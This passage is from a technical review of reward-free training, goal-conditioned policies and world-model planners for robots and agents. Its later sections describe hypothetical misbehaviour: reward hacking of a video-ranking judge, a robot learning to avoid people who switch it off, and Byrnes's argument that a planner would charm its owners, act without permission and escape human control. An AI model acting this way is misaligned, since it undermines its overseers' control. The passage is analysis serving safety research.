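The cloning objective is the total log-probability that the new policy gives to the relabelled actions in an attempt, averaged over attempts. T is the number of steps, and α is the largest difference between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that made the attempts. With 10 steps and an α of 0.01, the middle term is only 0.036. With an α of 0.1 it is 3.6, which is too large to be useful because J can't exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the robot keeps making new attempts with its latest policy.

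The objective J depends only on where the robot is at the end, so a slow, reliable route scores higher than a risky shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues report better results than existing RL algorithms on several simulated tasks, such as pushing objects and opening a door.

Relabelling also discards information. The robot learns from the trip how to reach the sink, but nothing in the training data marks those movements as a bad way to reach the table. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the central limitation of the method and proposes adding negative feedback about the original goal.

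### Asking for a high score

The requested outcome can also be a score. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the policy a desired return as an input instead of training it to predict or maximise rewards. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) implemented this as a working algorithm that follows commands such as "earn this much reward in this many steps".

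In the smallest example, one action earns 2 points, and another earns 1 point and ends the attempt. After the first action, the only available move loses 1 point. A command to earn 2 points in one step selects the first action, and a command to earn 1 point in one step selects the second. A command to earn 1 point in two steps selects the first action, because earning 2 points and then losing 1 leaves 1.

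The system starts with random actions and keeps only its highest-scoring attempts. It trains on those, then aims for a return between their average return and one standard deviation above it. Reward therefore determines which attempts the system learns from, much as it does when a system imitates only successful attempts.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to fixed recordings, using the type of network behind language models. Each recording becomes a sequence that lists the return still to come, the situation and the action at each step, and the network learns to predict the actions. At run time, the designers supply a high return as a kind of prompt. If they ask for 10 and the first step earns 3, the program lowers the request to 7 for the next step.

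Chen and colleagues tested the network on four Atari games, scaling the scores so that a professional player's score is 100. The network scored 268 on Breakout, compared with 211 for a leading RL method for recorded data and 139 for plain cloning. On Qbert it scored only 15, compared with 104 for the RL method. They also tried cloning only the best-scoring part of the data in simulated movement tasks. When data was plentiful, this often worked about as well as the network, which suggests that asking the network for a high return mostly makes it imitate the good recordings.

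### When luck looks like skill

Suppose the robot can carry one cup, which always earns 5, or a tall stack, which earns 10 if it arrives and −10 if it falls. The stack arrives 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.

The robot records 1,000 trips, half of each kind. About 50 of them earn 10, and the robot carries a stack in all of those. A policy trained on these records, or on a million like them, will therefore carry a stack every time it is asked for a return of 10. The 450 or so trips in which the stack fell don't correct this, because the policy learned them as examples of how to earn −10.

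Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula for what such a policy does with unlimited data:

probability of an action = its frequency in the records × chance that it earns the requested return / overall frequency of that return

For the stack, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but the robot tried the good one in only 10% of its recorded trips and the bad one in the rest. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all trips, so a policy asked for success chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, when always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

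Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the same action almost always has the same result, the designers request the right return, and enough recordings achieved that return. The last condition can require a very large number of recordings. In one of their examples, which involves no luck, the number needed grows roughly as 10 to the power of half the task's length, so a 20-step task needs about 10 billion. The method also can't, in general, join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, as traditional RL can.

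Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the usual tests hid the problem, because Atari games and simulated robots involve almost no chance. The same flaw affects relabelling. If the robot throws a cup and it happens to land upright on the table, the program stores the throw as a correct way to get a cup there.

Paster and colleagues' fix, called ESPER, sorts attempts into groups and replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. They train the sorting network so that knowing an attempt's group helps predict the robot's actions but not how the world responds. Trips with a stack then fall into one group, whether or not the stack arrived, and their average return is −8. Trips with one cup fall into another group, with an average of 5. The highest return anyone can now request is 5, and requesting it makes the robot carry a single cup.

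The experiments used a gambling task, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average score on each was 1.

| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a return | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| RL method for recorded data | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so requesting that average can produce a mixture of them. They instead train the policy on a learned summary of each attempt's future, and remove anything that depends on luck from the summary. To act, the system generates many possible summaries, estimates the average return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Both repairs estimate average returns, which is part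 of what return conditioning was meant to avoid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists luck among the fundamental limitations of return conditioning.

### Learning what each action makes more likely

Contrastive learning avoids some of these difficulties by estimating how much an action raises the chance of reaching a goal. One network turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible goal. Training gives a high score to pairs in which the goal really did come later in the same attempt, and a low score to pairs that the program has mixed up at random. With enough data, the score approaches

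log(chance of reaching the goal after this action / chance of reaching it in general)

If the cup ends up on the table 30% of the time after a certain movement and 10% of the time overall, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A lucky throw no longer looks like a good choice, because the throws that missed lower its score. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for whatever goal it receives.

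*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) combines this with self-chosen goals. During training, the system receives no demonstrations or outside rewards, and sets itself the goal of reaching situations it has rarely visited. Afterwards, it infers the goal of a single demonstration and pursues it without further training.

Inferring a demonstrator's goal requires accounting for how easy each possible goal is to reach. Suppose a person's route fits two goals equally well, standing in the middle of the kitchen and reaching a high shelf. People cross the middle of the kitchen on the way to almost anywhere, so the shelf is the better explanation. Wantlin and colleagues prove that a well-known earlier method can misidentify what a demonstrator is doing because it omits this correction. They also report better results than earlier methods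 that imitate from one demonstration, even on some tasks other than reaching a particular place.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Eysenbach and other researchers, 2025) showed that contrastive goal reaching benefits from very deep networks. Most RL research had used two to five layers. Increasing the number to as many as 1,024 raised performance on simulated walking and object-handling tasks by a factor of 2 to 50.

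Mathematically, this is still reinforcement learning. Wantlin and colleagues define a reward proportional to the chance that the next situation is the goal, and add a bonus for varied actions. But the same formula works for every goal, so designers don't have to write a score for each task.

### Early experience

Language-model agents usually learn from demonstrations, and many of the websites and tools they use don't report whether a task went well. A form may seem to go through even when half its entries are wrong. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model try its own actions at points in an expert's demonstration and learn from what happens next.

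At each situation in a demonstration, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. The program carries them out and records the results, such as an error message or a new page. Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways:

- **Next-state prediction.** The model learns to predict the text that follows each action, including the expert's. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The same weights make the predictions and choose the actions, so there is no separate world model for planning.
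- **Self-reflection.** The model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shopping task with a $20 budget, for example, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is too expensive and a $15 blue one is not.

The additional data can be much larger than the original. For a simulated household, the researchers had 21,031 expert actions and tried eight alternatives to each, which gave 189,279 results to predict, including those of the expert actions. They tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion weights, in eight environments. These are the results for the largest model. They are percentages of tasks completed, except for question answering, where the score measures how closely the answers match the correct ones.

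| Environment | Imitation only | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by searching | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
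| Using realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation for all three models in all eight environments, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. Next-state prediction helped most where the environment responded consistently, as in the shop, and self-reflection helped most where the model had to satisfy several constraints, as in travel planning. In unfamiliar household tasks, next-state prediction raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than in familiar ones. In the shop, training with early experience on an eighth of the demonstrations worked better than training without it on all of them.

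Seeing the results of actions seems to be essential. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Direct preference training, which treated the expert's action as preferred and the model's own as rejected, reached 53.1% before training collapsed.

Early experience also provides a better starting point for RL than imitation does. Zhang and colleagues applied the same amount of GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, to each version of the model. In the shop, the 8-billion-weight model reached 80.5% when RL followed imitation, 91.4% when it followed next-state prediction, and 89.8% when it followed self-reflection. On household tasks, the same three starting points led to 93.8%, 97.7% and 98.5%. With RL alone, the model reached 0.8% in the shop. Zhang and colleagues write that the advantage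 of early experience never reverses during RL, but their detailed results include exceptions. On one of the four sets of search questions, both early-experience versions of the 7-billion-weight model were ahead of the imitation version before RL but behind it afterward, scoring 45.9 and 46.5 against 47.7. They stayed ahead on average over all four sets.

The new training signals involve no reward, but some of the demonstrations depended on it. For customer service, a model attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept only attempts that earned the full reward. The search demonstrations came from a model trained with RL, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Early experience therefore shows how much a model can learn from the results of its actions once something else has identified good actions. The method also assumes that the expert's choice is best. Self-reflection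 brought smaller gains when the model compared many alternatives, partly because it had to explain why they were worse even though some would also have worked.

### Is the order of video frames a reward?

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) describe their method as reward-free control from video. They shuffle frames from recordings of experts and train a vision-language model to put them back in order, which teaches the model something about what progress looks like. They then freeze the model and use it to judge another system while that system practises.

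Every 15 steps, the judge receives the system's latest frames in shuffled order and ranks them by how far the task seems to have advanced. The program calculates the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between this ranking and the true order. If the true order of four frames is 1, 2, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.8 if the judge ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3 and −1 if the judge reverses them. An RL algorithm then adjusts the system to get higher correlations.

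The correlation is a reward in the ordinary sense, since training uses it to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Maksyuta and colleagues call it a reward in their equations, and they also use RL to train the judge. "Reward-free" means only that the game or robot simulator supplies no score. Under the three questions for classifying methods, the evaluation now comes from a model trained on experts' videos, but it is still used during training.

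The judge can work very well as a reward. On three levels of the puzzle game Catrap, systems trained with it succeeded 100%, 72% and 32% of the time, compared with 50%, 7% and 20% for systems rewarded only for finishing the level. Frequent signs of progress are easier to learn from than a single reward at the end. On the action game Kirby, however, systems trained with the judge succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 40% for those rewarded for finishing. The judge also transferred surprisingly well. After it was trained on videos of simulated robot arms, the systems it rewarded succeeded 100%, 87% and 53% of the time on the same Catrap levels.

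Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that the method may help to avoid specification gaming, which they also call reward hacking. Their own results give reasons for doubt:

- In robot-arm tasks, the judge sometimes gave high scores to movements that looked plausible but failed.
- With one training algorithm, the reward rose steadily while the success rate didn't, because the program scored stretches too short to contain the whole task. Starting new attempts from the best end point so far solved this.
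- When the researchers played a recording forwards and backwards in a loop, a judge that saw only one second at a time kept adding reward, although nothing was being achieved. Windows of a few seconds mostly avoided this.
- An undertrained judge gave 0.66 to a character walking into a dead end and only 0.15 to one making clear progress.

### A policy that can pursue any goal

Relabelling uses no external score, so a flawed reward can't shape the policy. The risk comes instead from the goals people request. A robot that has learned to put a cup anywhere can put it on the table or upside down on someone's laptop, and its training gives it no preference between the two. Whoever makes the request chooses the goal, including anyone who gains access without permission. Zhang and colleagues warn that reducing the data agents need could also make it easier to train them for malicious purposes.

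A request can also leave out something important. If it specifies only where the cup should end up, a route that knocks over a vase satisfies it as well as any other. Requesting a modest return might limit how much a system tries to achieve, since Srivastava and colleagues found that their systems could adjust their behaviour to different requested returns. But they also warn that a system that keeps only its best attempts may not reliably follow requests for low returns.

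A system that learns from its own actions will also take some bad ones. In the simulated shop, one alternative the model tried was clicking "Buy Now" before it had chosen the right colour, which completed the purchase. On a real website, that would have cost money. A system that deliberately seeks out situations it has rarely visited will end up in some that people have good reason to avoid.

A system trained without reward can still learn instrumental behaviour. Suppose the robot charges its battery before half of its recorded trips, and reaches a distant room 90% of the time when it has charged and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If someone then asks it to reach that room, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 90%, that it will charge first, even though nobody rewarded it for charging. If a person in the recordings sometimes switched the robot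 off on the way, the same calculation would favour routes that avoid that person.

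## Can planning with a learned world model replace reward training?

A policy that takes a goal as input has to learn during training which actions suit which goals. A planner chooses its actions when it acts, by comparing the results its world model predicts. It needs no reward or practice at the task. These planners can now control real robot arms for short tasks. For longer tasks, researchers have brought back a learned policy to suggest actions, and systems trained with reward still achieve far more.

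*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for several kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. A planner needs only a model that predicts the results of actions, and that model can leave out most details of the scene.

### How model-predictive control works

Model-predictive control is planning that starts afresh after every action or two. Suppose the designers of the kitchen robot give it a photograph of the cup standing on the table, called the goal image. The robot then repeats these steps:

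1. An encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. The program draws many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts what the encoding of the scene will be afterwards.
4. The program measures how far each prediction is from the encoding of the goal image, and keeps the closest few sequences.
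5. It draws new sequences around the average of those few, and repeats steps 3 to 5 for several rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new camera image and starts again.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is called the cross-entropy method. Starting again after each action lets the robot correct for wrong predictions before they build up.

Real encodings contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. The current scene is (0, 0), the goal is (10, 4), and the distance is the sum of the differences. The program tries three actions:

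| Action | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm forward | (6, 0) | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 8 cm forward and 4 cm left | (8, 4) | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 4 cm right | (0, −4) | 10 + 8 = 18 |

It keeps the first two, which average 7 cm forward and 2 cm left, and draws the next candidates around that average. One of them might be 9 cm forward and 4 cm left, with a distance of 1.

Looking one action ahead is enough here because every good move brings the cup closer to the goal. If a vase stood in the way, the first move around it might take the cup further away, and a planner that looked only one action ahead would reject that move. Looking further ahead solves this but makes the search much larger. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 one-step plans and 100,000 five-step plans.

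The distance from the goal is a score but not a reward, because the program uses it only to choose actions and never to adjust the weights. If the designers replace the goal image with one of the cup in the sink, the robot takes the cup to the sink without retraining.

### From internet video to a robot arm

By 2017, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine were planning robot movements with a learned predictive model. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the model predict the encoding of the missing parts. Predicting encodings instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

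They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million weights, to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene. It learned from under 62 hours of video of robot arms that people had steered by remote control. The data included the arms' movements but no rewards, task descriptions or record of whether the attempts succeeded. Because people had chosen the movements, though, the recordings showed many useful ways of handling objects.

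The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, an existing policy trained on over a million robot recordings. They fine-tuned Octo by behavioural cloning with relabelled goals, using the full collection that the 62 hours came from. Each system had ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo (cloned policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
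|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials. An observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, though the planner's lead over Octo on that task is too large to be luck.

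The planner did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, but people had done part of the planning for the pick-and-place task by supplying three goal images. These showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of actions. For grasping, the planner had only one goal image.

Planning was also slow. The program took 16 seconds to plan each action, testing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The 18 actions of a pick-and-place task therefore needed almost five minutes of planning. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, each action took four minutes to plan, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

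The planner was also sensitive to camera position. It had to infer from the image which way the arm would move, often with the robot's base out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

### What larger world models can do

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) reported the effects of making such models larger. The researchers trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. All the models used the same frozen encoder, a newer version of Meta's.

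Prediction error on unfamiliar scenes followed a scaling law, a formula that relates error to the amount of computation used in training:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, E is a floor that more computation can't lower, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. In an ordinary power law, γ is 0, and every tenfold increase in C removes the same proportion of the error above the floor. Here the proportion grows as C increases. With the constants for a real robot, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes about 46% of the error above the floor, and going from 10²¹ to 10²² removes about 58% of what is left. When fitted only to models with up to 2 billion weights, the formula predicted the errors of the two larger models well, and its predictions were off by only a third to a half as much as the ordinary power law's.

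By 10²² operations, most of the remaining error is the floor. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied recordings, not just larger models. The floor also depends on how the models are trained, and it fell when the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead, rather than two, from their own predictions.

In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in order of difficulty:

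- **Reaching a position** began to work at about 10²⁰ operations.
- **Moving a held object** began to work at about 3 × 10²⁰.
- **Reaching around an appliance** improved sharply at about 10²¹. Models with fewer than 300 million weights typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side.
- **Pushing an object towards a target** worked only above about 10²², a level of training that only the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights received. Success here meant only that the object had moved in the right direction.

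Going around the appliance depended on training the model to make longer predictions. Without that training, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion.

On a real robot arm, each model had 30 attempts at three tasks, guided by a single image of the final result. This is harder than following a series of images, so the success rates aren't comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's. Zholus and colleagues also tested two policies from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7. These policies received written instructions and had 50 attempts at each task.

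| System | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million weights | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST (policy) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (policy) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. The smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The evidence that size helped with picking and placing is much weaker, since the largest model succeeded 8 times out of 30 and the smallest 5 times.

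The policies did best at picking and placing. Zholus and colleagues suggest this is because the policies' fine-tuning data contained many such tasks and rarely included verbs like "lift". A planner with a goal image doesn't need to interpret verbs, but someone has to produce the image first. The researchers moved the robot and the object into the final position and photographed them. The policies are also older than π0.7, which worked well even with unfamiliar arms.

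### How far ahead can a planner look?

A planner becomes less reliable as it plans further ahead, because the world model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions and its errors accumulate. Smaller models make planning faster but don't remove this limit. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards. The model had only 15 million weights, took a few hours to train on a single graphics processor, and could produce a complete plan in under a second.

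Training the two parts together can cause collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same numbers, making the predictor always right and the model useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term in the loss, which pushes the encodings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The trained model's prediction error rose clearly when an object in a video jumped to another place, but much less when an object changed colour. This suggests that the model had learned something about how objects move. However, Maes and colleagues describe its planning as limited to short horizons, and it needs recordings that cover the possible situations well.

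*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) makes the search easier by adding a policy. A planner like LeWorldModel starts from random actions, most of which are useless. LeWAM's policy learns to produce actions like those in the recordings, given the goal, which gives the search sensible starting points. The world model predicts where each set of actions leads, and the program adjusts the actions slightly so that the predicted result is closer to the goal. It then selects the best plan.

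Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four of those tasks, LeWAM planned 32 times as fast. When the goal was 100 steps away, its average success rate on those four tasks was 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

Much of LeWAM's success comes from the policy. Without any planning, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time on average across four tasks. Planning added 14.7 percentage points on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. Fu and colleagues also tested the policy without planning on a real robot, where it succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 38.9% and 28.9% for two established policies. LeWAM uses no reward, but it relies on imitation as well as planning.

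Other systems use a world model to make reward training more efficient. Maes and colleagues describe a line of work, including the Dreamer series, in which RL trains a policy inside the world model using predicted rewards. After training, the policy acts without the world model, which the designers can discard. This avoids slow planning at run time, but a new task generally needs a new reward and more training.

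### LeCun's case for abandoning RL

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* and *LeWorldModel*, argues that planning should largely replace RL. Gold's *MPC Outshines RL in Trials* reproduces a post in which LeCun says he has made this point since at least 2016. His main complaint is that RL needs "ridiculously large numbers of trials to learn any new task", whereas a planner with a good world model and a good objective can attempt a new task without any trials.

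In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) contrasts two ways to build an agent. One predicts an action directly from the situation, which LeCun says leaves the agent unable to imagine what its actions will do. The other searches for actions that a world model predicts will accomplish the task. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without being taught. On this view, people can do this because they have already learned how the world works by observing it. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a typical language model.

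The slides advise researchers to "abandon reinforcement learning" except when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Researchers can then use it to adjust the world model or the critic, a network that estimates how good a predicted situation is. For example, if the kitchen robot predicts that the cup will stay where the robot puts it, but the cup slides off, the robot's predictions or estimates need correcting.

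This exception could be large, because a planner may depend more on its critic as tasks get longer. The robot can correct its world model without reward by comparing its prediction with what happened. But a planner that can look only five steps ahead on a 100-step task also needs a critic to estimate how promising the fifth step is, and learning such estimates from experience is a standard part of RL. The planners TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which Zholus and colleagues describe, already combine a world model with learned estimates of this kind.

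Direct comparisons give LeCun some support. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, compares planning with RL on recordings without rewards and makes a case for planning. However, fixed recordings remove one of RL's usual advantages, the ability to collect new experience as the system improves. *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning* (Join and Fliess, 2025) takes up LeCun's criticism with a simulated car. Methods from control theory steered the car around unexpected obstacles without RL, but it is a textbook example with simple, known equations of motion, which nobody has for a task like folding a shirt.

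The strongest evidence against abandoning RL is what reward-trained systems can do. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leading language models, which receive a great deal of reward training, have since solved major open problems in mathematics. In these fields, a computer can make and check millions of attempts, so a method that needs many of them has little disadvantage.

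LeCun's complaint has more force in robotics, where trials are expensive. But RL needs far fewer trials when it starts from a capable policy. For example, Amin and colleagues' robot became reliable at folding shirts after about 1,200 practice attempts, and shirt folding is more delicate than anything the planners above have done.

LeCun could reply that those attempts taught the robot one skill, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC moved unfamiliar objects without practising. Planning has an advantage when tasks change often and each one is short. Whether it can handle longer tasks depends on having "a good world model", and how to build one remains unsolved.

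### Do trained policies contain world models too?

LeCun's contrast assumes that a policy that maps situations to actions lacks a model of what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy must have such a model if it is good at enough different goals.

Their theorem applies to a world with a finite number of situations, in which each action leads to each possible next situation with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, or at least 90% of it when δ = 0.1.

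The proof shows how to extract the probabilities by watching the agent choose. Suppose a certain movement of the kitchen robot puts the cup on a tray 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find out. The observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Press button A, then make the movement ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Press button B, then make the movement ten times and succeed more than k times.

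The robot must choose a button before it makes any movements, so a competent robot will choose the more likely option. If k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the robot presses B. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses A. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The observer has only seen the robot's choices, so this information must be in the robot's policy.

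If p is the true probability, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 when the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 with 101 and 0.02 with 1,001. With δ = 0.9 and 1,001 sub-goals, the limit is 0.06, so even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it achieves this rate on long enough goals.

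The theorem allows an agent to know little about rare events. If the movement breaks the cup once in 1,000 attempts, then with δ = 0.1 and 101 sub-goals, the estimate can be wrong by almost five times the true probability. The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly even if its choices provide no information about these probabilities.

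One experiment tested a version of the method on agents in a small random world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof requires an agent that sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, though the model extracted from an agent that acts at random is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

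Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They see this as a reason to build explicit world models, since designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning one. But the result also weakens the case against RL, because the theorem applies to a competent agent however it was trained. Reward training that produced such an agent would also have produced a world model.

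The theorem doesn't show that a policy uses its model to plan. The policy may choose well without comparing predicted outcomes, as the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations played without searching. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that is good at only one goal, such as the agents that ran to the end of each CoinRun level.

A planner and a sufficiently general policy may therefore contain much the same information about the world, but they store it differently. The planner's designers can inspect and change its world model and objective separately, though they still have to choose a safe objective. In a policy, knowledge of the world and the tendency to pursue particular outcomes are mixed in the same weights. Richens and colleagues' method can recover the knowledge, but it requires researchers to know which goal the agent is pursuing at the time. To discover an unknown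 goal from an agent's behaviour, researchers normally need a world model first.

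## Can a planner be given a safe objective?

Designers can change a planner's objective without retraining it, but this helps only if they know what the objective should be. They can write it by hand, have the system infer it from people's behaviour, or assume that it will be partly wrong and limit the damage. These methods work in simple settings, but none yet gives good reason to trust a planner much more capable than today's.

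### Guardrail costs

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a planner with two kinds of cost. The task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail costs measure danger, and the planner adds them up over every step it predicts:

total cost = task cost of the final situation + guardrail costs of all the situations along the way

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying hot tea, and a child is sitting between it and the table. It compares two plans:

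| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail costs, step by step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the cup over the child's head | 1 | 0 + 8 + 0 | 9 |
| Go round the child and stop slightly short | 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

If the robot had only the task objective, it would pass the cup over the child. A guardrail that checked only the final situation would not prevent this, because the cup ends up safely on the table.

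LeCun wants the guardrails to be "immutable", so that no later learning can weaken them. They would apply at every level of a plan. In a plan to travel from New York to Paris, for example, they would also constrain how the system gets to the airport and how it finds a taxi to get there. When the outcome is uncertain, the planner could prepare for the worst case. LeCun describes such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

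LeCun considers language models, by contrast, uncontrollable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the acceptable range, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1% and 1,000 tokens, this is 37%. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, so it underestimates the probability for models that notice and correct their errors. LeCun has not changed his position since. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". AMI Labs, the company he chairs, has raised over $1 billion to build planners, and its design still includes guardrails.

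Guardrails have an advantage over safety training because they apply to every decision and engineers can test them separately. But they cover only the dangers that designers thought of, and they work only if the world model predicts those dangers. If the model doesn't predict that the child will stand up, the guardrail cost of passing close by is 0.

### Byrnes's objection

LeCun first set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He calls the fixed part of the objective the intrinsic cost and compares it to innate drives in animals. He suggests terms for "pain" (such as too much force on a joint), "hunger" (a low battery) and curiosity, along with social terms that lower the cost when a robot is with people or being praised and raise it when people are in pain. The critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost a situation will lead to later.

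Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a capable planner built this way would probably try to escape human control. The argument has three premises:

1. Several of the proposed drives would give the planner instrumental goals.
2. Nobody knows how to write a cost that would make a planner care about people.
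3. If designers train a network to provide that cost, the planner will search for cases where the network is wrong.

A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. It might charm its owners or arrange to recharge without their permission. A curious robot also has a reason to avoid depending on people who might not give it enough new things to explore. Designers can't simply delete these drives, because curiosity may be essential for learning a good world model, and useful tasks, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives.

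People have selfish drives too, but most also have drives towards kindness. Some mechanism in the brain must produce these, but nobody knows how to code it. The 2022 paper describes such drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in a plausible version. In it, workers watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, interacting with them and receiving praise, and on whether the people are happy or in pain. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

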